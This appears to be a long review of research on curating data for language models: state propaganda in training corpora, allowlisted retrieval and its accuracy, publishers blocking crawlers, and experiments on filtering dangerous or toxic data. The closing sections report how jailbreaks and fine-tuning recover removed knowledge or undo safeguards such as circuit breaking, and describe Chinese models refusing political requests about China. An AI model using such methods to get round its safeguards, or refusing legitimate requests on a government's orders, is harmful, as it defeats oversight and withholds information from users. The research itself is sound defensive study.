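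Larger models showed a bigger difference. A language model judged the Chinese answer to be more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The figures for Anthropic's models were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The difference also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. For countries with less press freedom, models tended to give more favourable answers about the government in the local language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little or leaned slightly the other way. The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

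This last result is only a correlation. Ordinary people in less free countries may also write more favourably about their governments, out of patriotism or fear, and developers may post-train models differently in different languages. The main studies used models that are now old, though Waight and colleagues' companion website includes a repeat with newer ones.

Bladon and Bent's results are compatible with some influence from pretraining text. All seven of their base models became more favourable to China when given the incidents in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81 on the log-odds scale. Waight and colleagues' account predicts shifts in this direction, but these shifts are small compared with the 3.06 that Qwen gained from post-training.

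### Why blocking official sites misses most of it

A curator who blocked Chinese government and news sites to keep out government messages would still let in most of the matched documents. Waight and colleagues checked the documents' addresses against Chinese government domains and a list of more than 3,000 Chinese news sites. These sites accounted for 12.2% of the matched documents, compared with 7.64% of all Chinese documents.

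At those rates, blocking every site on the list would remove about 14 million documents, of which only about 380,000 matched the state-coordinated collections. About 2.7 million matching documents would remain. The researchers think their list may miss some official sites, so a more complete list would remove more matching documents.

Much of the remaining text is on pages that repeat only a passage or a set of official phrases. The ten sites with the most matched documents include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. An allowlist would keep out these pages, but it could let in the original scripts. Both party and commercial newspapers published scripted articles, and a list of established Chinese newspapers would include both kinds. Excluding all of these newspapers would also remove their ordinary reporting on courts, schools and local business.

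In some small languages, government outlets supply a sizable share of the web itself. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb and FineWeb2 corpora for outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These outlets supply well under 1% of pages in English, but 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian.

Some state-funded outlets are editorially independent. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, state-funded outlets supply 7.7% of pages, and all of them are independent. In Uyghur, government-controlled outlets supply 58.5% of the state-media pages. A rule against all state media would therefore remove independent news in Nynorsk along with propaganda in Uyghur.

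### Who decides, and by what test

Every list of trusted sources depends on someone's judgement. Curators differ in how they choose sources and in what a publisher can do about being rejected.

The Latvian company Tilde built the model TildeOpen for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they removed Russian state propaganda from its training data. They first used blocklists of websites linked to propaganda, citing the work of bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they sorted that text into 200 topics by vocabulary and removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. The removed topics made up about 5% of Russian documents.

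A regulator's ban is at least a public decision, and a website's owner can usually challenge it in court. Tilde's staff chose which topics to remove, and documents were filtered by subject, not accuracy. This can remove a Russian exile's criticism of the invasion or a gay Muscovite's memoir along with the propaganda. The writers would be unlikely to find out or have a chance to appeal. Because the topic filter applied only to Russian, the model could still learn about the war from text in Ukrainian and other languages.

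**China's approved data.** *Position* gathers reports on how the Chinese government influences training data. Rules from 2023 require generative AI output to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or harms the nation's image. Companies remove problematic text and compile databases of sensitive keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has been developing a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training.

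Here the party sets the standard for trusted sources, and its own newspaper helps choose the text. An excluded critic would have to appeal to the authorities they had criticised. Control continues after pretraining. The regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party.

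The resulting models show some of the same priorities. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese-developed models refused more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. The study can't separate the effects of regulation from those of training data or the developers' own choices.

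**Wikipedia's source ratings.** Volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia keep a public list of ratings for news outlets whose reliability they have often debated. They decide the ratings by consensus in open discussions, based mainly on an outlet's reputation for checking facts and correcting errors. Anyone can read the reasons and ask for a new discussion. This is the most open of the four processes, but the people who take part are not a representative sample of readers. They also rate outlets as evidence for statements in an encyclopedia, so a poorly rated outlet may still be a good source on what its readers believe.

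*Position* also reports that the Trump administration has pressed technology companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his own company's model. On this account, officials or an owner decide which answers are acceptable based on their own views, and users who object can do little except switch to another model. These cases involved instructions and post-training more than lists of sources, but a list would give officials and owners something else to control.

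Even a careful outside rating can change suddenly. Li, Haider and colleagues took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control. In 2025, the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to state-controlled. A developer who admitted only independent outlets would have had to drop Voice of America that year, including articles published long before the change. The same test excludes Al Jazeera, also labeled state-controlled. The test measures an outlet's independence from government and does not directly measure whether its reports are true.

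### Filtering as a tool for censors

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann argue that people who develop better ways to control models are unintentionally helping censors. A classifier that removes bomb-making instructions can remove a political opinion if someone changes its training examples. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to consider deliberate misuse, not to stop their work, and they call for competition between models, better auditing and public education.

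Someone could control a model at several points. Filtering the pretraining data changes the model most deeply, but it takes the most computing, expertise and access, so only a large developer or a government that can compel one is likely to manage it. Hidden instructions added to each conversation are easy to write but have a more superficial effect. A government can also influence foreign models indirectly by censoring the public web from which their developers collect text.

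Ball and Hackemann count filtering as misuse if it violates recognised human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. It therefore matters whether developers disclose their filtering, as well as what they remove. Tilde published its list of removed subjects, so outsiders can criticise it. The leading American developers don't describe their filters in enough detail in their public summaries for anyone to do the same.

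Their argument is weaker for simple blocklists, which censors used long before language models. Better research makes more difference to classifiers, which can find an unwanted idea even when a page avoids the obvious keywords. Feng and colleagues similarly warned in 2023 that filtering data to reduce political bias could lead to censorship and exclude people from political participation.

The main reply is that a developer who doesn't curate is also making a choice. The contents of an unfiltered crawl depend on what other people decide to publish, block and give away free. Li, Haider and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, but labels from 2022 showed a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

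The sharpest rise began in late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. The researchers attribute the drop to publishers opting out of crawling. If developers respected the opt-outs and changed nothing else, a growing share of their state-media text would have come from controlled outlets. When such outlets publish most of the available pages on a topic, a model can learn a falsehood simply because it is common.

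The reply justifies doing something about propaganda, but not necessarily removing it. Developers can also add independent publishers' archives, as GPT-NL's developers did with Dutch newspapers. This improves the balance without deleting anyone's writing. Another option is to keep state media and label it with its source. Neither approach would catch official phrases that have spread to unrelated websites. Deliberate tampering may call for stricter measures.

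### Different values and false balance

People can agree on all the facts about childcare and still disagree about whether the state should pay for it. A model that serves them all should be able to explain each position in terms its supporters would accept. On factual questions, however, giving a well-supported claim and an unsupported one equal weight is false balance, which makes a model less accurate without making it fairer.

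Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the political make-up of their data so that others can trace its effects. They don't argue for equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents, because they consider complete neutrality impossible and note that giving every opinion an equal chance could mean making room for defences of Nazism. The ratio between left-leaning and right-leaning documents, whether 1.77 or 1, does not show whether a corpus is fair, because some of the documents may concern factual questions on which one side has much better evidence.

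Many disputes mix facts with values. Li, Haider and colleagues found that Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia annexed it. To explain the dispute, a model needs training data that includes both descriptions and shows who uses each. On matters of record, such as when Russian forces took control, the model should state the facts rather than a compromise between the two accounts.

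A curator can judge a source's accuracy separately from its opinions. For example, the curator could admit a socialist newspaper and a conservative one that both correct their errors, and reject websites of either leaning that invent stories. Including both leanings could help even a curator who cares only about facts, since in Feng and colleagues' misinformation tests, models trained on one side's media were worse at spotting that side's errors.

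Official sources need the same case-by-case judgement. Vaccine schedules differ between countries, and a smaller study by Waight and colleagues found signs that public health messages about them also influence models' answers. When a parent asks which vaccines a child should receive and when, the model usually needs the national schedule.

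## Retrieval limited to approved sources

When a parent asks about vaccines, a system with retrieval can fetch the current national schedule, so the answer doesn't have to depend on what the model learned in training. A curator can restrict the system to fetching from a list of trusted sources.

### Where the list enters

Retrieval usually takes five steps:

1. **Query.** The system turns the user's question into one or more searches.
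2. **Search.** It looks for matching documents in a stored collection or on the web.
3. **Ranking.** It sorts the matches and keeps the best few.
4. **Reading.** It puts text from those documents into the model's input, next to the question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes a reply, often with citations.

The strictest approach is to search a collection of only approved documents. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, did this with the public information site of Japan's National Cancer Center. They converted every page to text, stored the text in a searchable database and instructed the model to indicate when the retrieved text didn't contain the answer. Another approach is to search the web but accept results only from listed domains, as the AI search company Perplexity allows.

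A developer can also just name preferred sites in the model's instructions, but this has much less effect. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested such a list for Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The share of the model's citations that went to the listed sites rose from 12% without the list to 21% with it.

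A list of approved domains is easier to inspect than a training filter, and a curator can change it in a day. But the model may still fill gaps in the approved text with what it learned in training. Unrestricted retrieval can supply material that a developer removed from the training data, including dangerous knowledge.

### Accuracy and unanswered questions

*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity systems on 130 neurology questions. Each system answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only two domains, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which system or setting had produced them.

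| System | Correct with the open web (%) | Correct with approved sites only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4 | 78.1 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2 | 89.0 |

The weakest system gained most from approved sources. When it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, its odds of a higher grade were halved. The strongest system's grades were not significantly linked to the kind of source it cited, perhaps because it was better at ignoring poor pages.

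The test favoured the approved list because the researchers had written the questions from the Academy's own guidelines. A curator rarely knows in advance which websites hold the answers. The gain can also disappear when a model already does well. In *A head-to-head comparison of the accuracy of commercially available large language models*, GPT-4 answered 98.9% of infection-control questions acceptably without restriction, and 97.9% when restricted to statements from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

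Nishisako and colleagues also measured how often a system declined to answer. They wrote 31 cancer questions that the approved site covered and 31 that it didn't, basing the second group on posts to a Japanese community forum. They counted invented names, false statements and potentially harmful claims without evidence as hallucinations. The table gives the results for GPT-4, as percentages of all the questions in each group.

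| Source of information | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved cancer site | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google results | 45 | 6 | 52 | 19 |
| No retrieval | 100 | 39 | 100 | 35 |

On the forum questions, six of the Google version's 16 answers (38%) contained hallucinations, about the same rate as with no retrieval. Its advantage on these questions came from answering fewer of them. The approved-site version answered none, but the researchers had chosen these questions because the site didn't cover them, so this result doesn't show how often real patients would go without an answer. The approved-site version also failed to answer nine of the 31 questions that the site did cover. The samples were small, one clinician did most of the grading, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

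The Icelandic experiment is a better guide to coverage because Einarsson and colleagues generated its 287 questions about Iceland and the EU from the themes of a live public debate. A Gemini model answered each question twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Reviewers judged that it had addressed the question 48.5% of the time with the vetted articles and 91.5% with the web. In most of the failures with the vetted articles, the model said it didn't have enough material.

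When the model did address the question, its factual accuracy was similar with the vetted articles (89%) and the web (85%). Reviewers considered 87% of these vetted-article answers nearly ready to publish, compared with 72% of the web answers. They also objected to at least one source in 35% of all the web answers they reviewed, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. Common complaints were that the source was partisan or an opinion piece. Answers with such sources read about as well as the others, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from the prose.

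The vetted version did worst on questions about the positions people take in the debate, leaving 59% unanswered, followed by 55% of historical questions. The researchers blame the age of the articles, which date from 2011 to 2013. Age can't be the whole explanation, because an old archive should be able to answer historical questions, and the lowest share unanswered, 31%, was for questions about the 2026 referendum itself, although there were only 12 of those.

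### A question about a local hospital

In one of the Japanese forum questions, someone in Sapporo's Kita Ward asked which hospital to choose for a friend with bile duct cancer.

A search of the national cancer site can find pages about bile duct cancer and its treatment, but the retrieved pages listed no hospitals in the ward, and the GPT-4 version correctly reported this. An older model using the same site suggested contacting a cancer consultation centre, which could help find an experienced hospital. Without retrieval, both models listed three hospitals, including one under a name that doesn't exist.

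The missing information is local. A hospital's website might show whether the hospital operates on bile duct cancer and how many of these operations it did last year. A patients' group might know how long people wait for a first appointment, but that knowledge might exist only in forum posts. A list of national medical authorities would not normally include either source.

Searching the whole web would also bring in worse material. When the researchers asked which mushroom works best against cancer, both Google-based versions recommended turkey tail, a claim the researchers classed as having no evidence. A more careful design would use the national site for treatment advice, hospital websites for the services they offer, and the patients' group only for practical experience. The system could then label each part of an answer with the kind of source that supports it.

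Approved sources can also be out of date. On 28 May 2026, Iceland's parliament approved a referendum for 29 August on whether to resume EU membership talks. Local news outlets could report the decision that day, but Evrópuvefur's archive had stopped in 2013, so it covered the earlier talks but not the referendum. An old archive is most harmful when it appears to answer a question, because the model may then present outdated facts instead of declining to answer.

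### Which sources AI search favours

Commercial AI search services don't usually limit themselves to a published list, but they can still rely heavily on a few outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,000 citations from users' conversations with 12 AI search models in spring 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

| Provider | Share of news citations going to its top 20 outlets (%) | Left-leaning outlets (%) | Right-leaning outlets (%) | High-quality outlets (%) |
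|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 96.2 |
| Google | 31.9 | 26.3 | 0.8 | 92.2 |
| Perplexity | 28.5 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 89.7 |

Reuters alone received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. Most citations from all three providers went to outlets in the political centre, but left-leaning outlets received far more than right-leaning ones. Yang measured an outlet's leaning by which American voters shared its links on Twitter, so the figures don't show whether the cited articles were slanted. Earlier audits found a similar lean in ordinary Google results. Yang's study also can't show how much of the imbalance comes from choosing outlets with high quality ratings.

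The lean isn't the same everywhere. In Iceland, the web version disproportionately cited news outlets with right-leaning audiences, and it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. When Einarsson and colleagues ran the same questions in the separate test of the preferred-site list, the lean disappeared and RÚV received 50 citations, with or without the list. They had changed little except the format in which the model reported its citations. An audit of one configuration may therefore be a poor guide to another that uses the same model.

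Asking in a different language doesn't necessarily bring in local sources either. Yang cites an audit of Microsoft's Copilot before Taiwan's 2024 election, which found that Copilot relied mainly on British and American outlets whichever language the researchers used.

AI search also draws on different websites from ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews (the summaries above those results) and its Gemini chatbot on 11,500 queries. The average overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary results, measured as the number of shared sources divided by the number of distinct sources in both lists combined, was 0.18. Two lists of ten would score about the same if they shared three sources. Both AI systems were less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions, and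 they cited more of Google's own sites, such as YouTube.

Search systems differ in how often they draw on social platforms and forums. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 queries to several systems and found that these sources supplied 13.4% of ordinary Google results, 8.5% of AI Overview citations and 0.1% of citations from an OpenAI model with web search. The OpenAI model took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works, compared with about 10% for both Google systems. Even when systems cited social media, their summaries used less of its content than of other sources.

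Audits differ on whether AI search uses better sources. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that AI Overviews cited more credible sites than the first page of ordinary results for the same trending queries. When Grossman and colleagues asked about American politicians, they found slightly more sources with questionable credibility ratings in AI Overviews, 11.4% compared with 10.6%. The two studies used different questions and rating scales.

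### How models judge credibility

After retrieval, a model may have to choose between documents that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations. It used invented sources so that what a model had learned in training about a real newspaper or agency couldn't affect its choice.

Their measure compares the model's choice with and without source names:

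source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability, P(A), of 0.5 when neither A nor a rival claim has a source. If P(A) rises to 0.7 when A comes from a government agency and the rival claim comes from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 0.2.

The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable when nothing else is known, but they could lead a model to favour a ministry over the local paper that exposed its mistake.

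Models that preferred more credible sources could switch to a less credible source's claim when it appeared more than once, although the repetition added no evidence. An approved list doesn't fully solve this, because several trusted outlets may print the same news agency report and make one source look like many. Schuster and colleagues used further training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences.

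### When the citation doesn't support the claim

A model can choose a good source and still misreport it. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

The EBU and BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31% of answers, including false claims that the assistants attributed to a broadcaster. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 20% of answers had major accuracy problems.

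The assistants had improved on questions about BBC news. According to ASIS International, 51% of answers had significant problems in an earlier BBC study, compared with 37% in this one. The broadcasters have a commercial and political interest in how AI companies use their work, and the models are now more than a year old. But Xu and colleagues found the same kind of fault in spring 2026. They split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% didn't appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. A source's credibility had little to do with whether the summary represented it faithfully, so a better list of sources would leave much of this problem in place.

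An AI assistant limited to an official source can still give explanations that the source doesn't support. Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) describes a pilot that connected an assistant to Uruguay's National Energy Balance, a government collection of figures on energy imports, generation and capacity. When someone asked about changes in the data, the assistant partly attributed them to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data.

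The explanation might have been true, since a dry year can reduce hydroelectric power, but the citation supported only the numbers. A reader could easily assume that it supported the explanation too. In response, the developers had people who knew the data review the answers, and wrote clearer descriptions of the data's units, dates and limits. The World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026) recommends that publishers also supply test questions, with notes on what their evidence can't establish.

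### Who lets the crawlers in

A curator can approve a newspaper that the system isn't allowed to use. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, examined the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, using credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023.

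Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred Google-Extended, the control that covers both training and grounding for Gemini. Gemini could therefore lose that share of a typical approved list drawn from these sites. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 major publishers that appeared regularly in ordinary Google results, including the BBC, Reuters, *The New York Times* and *Nature*, all of which blocked Google-Extended. The block doesn't apply to AI Overviews, but they also cited blocking sites less often than ordinary search returned them.

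Publishers have a financial reason to refuse to let AI systems retrieve their pages. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite carry advertising. But when reputable publishers withdraw and unreliable ones stay, systems that search the open web have worse sources to draw on.

Licensing deals can bring some publishers back. Before Yang began collecting data, OpenAI had announced content agreements with the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time*, *The Atlantic*, *Le Monde* and the owner of the Spanish newspapers *El País* and *AS*. Those eight outlets received 37% of the OpenAI models' news citations. The *Financial Times* received 7.0%, but it wasn't among the top 20 outlets for Google or Perplexity. Yang didn't test whether the deals caused these differences,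 and some of these outlets would rank highly anyway because of their size and reputation.

Grossman and colleagues call for revenue arrangements that give publishers a reason to keep their content available. Individual deals are likely to favour large publishers, since a developer gains less from negotiating with a village newspaper or a patients' forum. A developer who wants such sources on an approved list may need to negotiate with many of them together.

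## Experiments on whether cleaner training data makes models safer

Many developers want to keep harmful text out of training data, even though retrieval can still give a model that text later. Post-training can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request, but the knowledge behind the answer usually remains. People can often recover it with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) or with fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Developers hope that a model trained without the harmful text will have no such knowledge to recover.

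Reflection AI partly followed this reasoning with Beam. The company removed explicit material and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, but also gave the model separate safety training. It plans to add filters for individual harms.

How well filtering works depends on the risk. Experiments support filtering out dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a virus more infectious. For toxic speech and bad dispositions, such as a tendency to deceive, adding data has often mattered more than filtering.

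### Cleaning a corpus repeatedly

*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes filtering the same corpus several times. A developer trains a model, has it score every document against written rules, drops those that break the rules, and trains a new model on the rest. The new model then filters the corpus again.

The proposal assumes that much harmful text, such as racist rhetoric, conspiracy theories and descriptions of gore, teaches a model almost nothing useful. Early rounds could then remove a lot of text with almost no loss of useful knowledge. The hard choices would come later, with text that has both good and bad uses, such as chemistry that helps both researchers and weapon makers.

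If each round of filtering removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, then (1 − p)^n of the original amount is left after n rounds. Later rounds would probably catch a smaller fraction, but they could still help. For example, if the first round catches 80% and the second catches half of the rest, 10% is left.

Young proves that the process must eventually stop, because each round can only remove documents. The final model would then approve every document in its training data. This is a weak guarantee, since even an empty corpus would meet it. Young also acknowledges that vague or mistaken rules would produce a corpus with the same faults.

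Young's formula underestimates how much useful text filtering can remove. It puts the maximum share of useful documents lost at S × B / U, where S is the fraction of harmful documents removed, B is the number of documents that are both useful and harmful, and U is the number of useful documents. Suppose there are 1,000 useful documents and 100 harmful ones, with 50 in both groups. By the formula, removing half of the harmful documents would lose at most 2.5% of the useful ones. But if the 50 documents removed are the ones in both groups, the loss is 5%. The formula also leaves out harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake.

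The proposal's best feature is that people can check the result by reading a sample of the final corpus, whereas nobody can yet inspect a model directly to see what it has learned. An allowlist has the same advantage. However, Young ran no experiments and leaves open whether a model trained on little harmful text can still recognise it.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that know little about biological weapons. They used fairly harmless facts about viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in for dangerous ones. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the DCLM web corpus.

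They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The stricter of their two filters removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. The milder filter, which had a classifier review the flagged documents in the final stage, removed 5.0% of that stage's documents. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

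A model can score 46% on the standard test, which has four options per question, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

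This matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't stop people from retraining them. The protection is still limited, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would have more trouble finding good training text, because the biology documents and similar test materials cost more than $200,000 to make.

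Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, a closely related one. Their method could remove a clause about food poisoning from an article about growing vegetables in water and keep the rest.

The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model did. Removing whole documents was much less effective, and the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the computing to match that result. Both methods worked better as models grew. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores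 in biology, but not in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also tested how easily someone could restore the medical knowledge by fine-tuning. They compared the filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through "unlearning", a kind of post-training meant to remove knowledge. At the largest size, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

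### When the information arrives with the question

Filtering training data keeps a model from learning certain information, but the model can still use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. A model with web search could find such text itself.

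O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model might add little. They found that circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using the abstracts. But when they combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

Because a filtered model can still use new information, a company that keeps the model on its own servers could let only approved researchers use a database of the removed material. Filtering would then reduce the risk from the model's own knowledge, but the company would still have to control what the model can look up.

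These experiments tested models on exam questions, not on whether they could help someone build a weapon. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from what it knows. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) found a small-scale version of this problem in an artificial medical world with clear safety rules, where models trained only on safe text still produced unsafe behaviour by combining what they had learned.

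### Toxic text and later correction

A model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts, since it can build an insult from ordinary words. Longpre and colleagues had already found that filtering toxic text from training data made models worse at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering also makes a model's own toxicity harder to correct.

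The researchers trained one-billion-parameter Olmo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The 4chan text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total, and they trained two models at each level.

They expected more toxic text to give the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. Models often represent a concept as a direction in a space of many dimensions. When there are more concepts than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measured this overlap with an entanglement score:

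E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i is a unit vector in the direction for concept i. The score is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the directions for toxicity and anger are 30 degrees apart, the score for toxicity is at least 0.87, and pushing a model away from toxicity will also push it away from ordinary discussion of anger.

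Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in a toy model, which had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. Some overlap was unavoidable, because with N directions in M dimensions, the highest entanglement score can't be lower than √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. Features that were rare in the training data scored higher than the others, but their scores fell towards the average of about 0.8 as the researchers added examples of them.

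The evidence for the Olmo models is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect toxic text from the activity in different parts of each model. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The gain was larger in some of the parts that were already best at detecting toxicity.

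The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. They asked the models for respectful answers and used two forms of post-training, in which a model learns either from example answers or from pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as it writes. The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and lower is better for both measures.

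| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Request for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
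| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on data that included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic whenever the same correction was applied to both. Strong steering made the 4chan model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the last row exaggerates its advantage. A fairer comparison is between the clean model with strong steering and the 4chan model with medium steering, which had similar losses. Their toxicity scores were 19.8 and 8.2, respectively.

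With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan text. Beyond that, it rose again but stayed below the clean model's level. With the two forms of post-training, the best amount was 10% or 15%, depending on the test. These figures come from small models with little training, so they are a poor guide to how much toxic text a large developer should use.

The researchers also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated jailbreaks. With strong steering, 46% of the attacks worked on the clean model and 38.5% worked on the model with 10% 4chan text. The difference is 15 attacks, which could be due to chance.

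Developers who release a model without any correction are therefore better off filtering out toxic text, while those who plan to correct the model may do better to keep some of it. But if someone later removes the correction, a model trained on more toxic text will probably be more abusive.

### Refusing harmful requests

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models comply with harmful requests. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. After they gave all the models the same safety training, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests.

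The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. This training had nothing to do with safety, but it weakened the models' refusals. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | Average of nine ability tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
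| Score-0 pages and rewritten versions of pages that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1 | Not reported |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0 | 42.9 |

Filtering alone made the models less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They also warn that training only on safe pages could leave a model with less factual knowledge, but the average score in their tests barely changed.

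A language model wrote the additional text from the harmful pages. One page, about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The rewritten text explains why the lynching was wrong, but its opening omits the place and year. Rewriting can therefore lose historical detail even when it is meant to preserve that detail.

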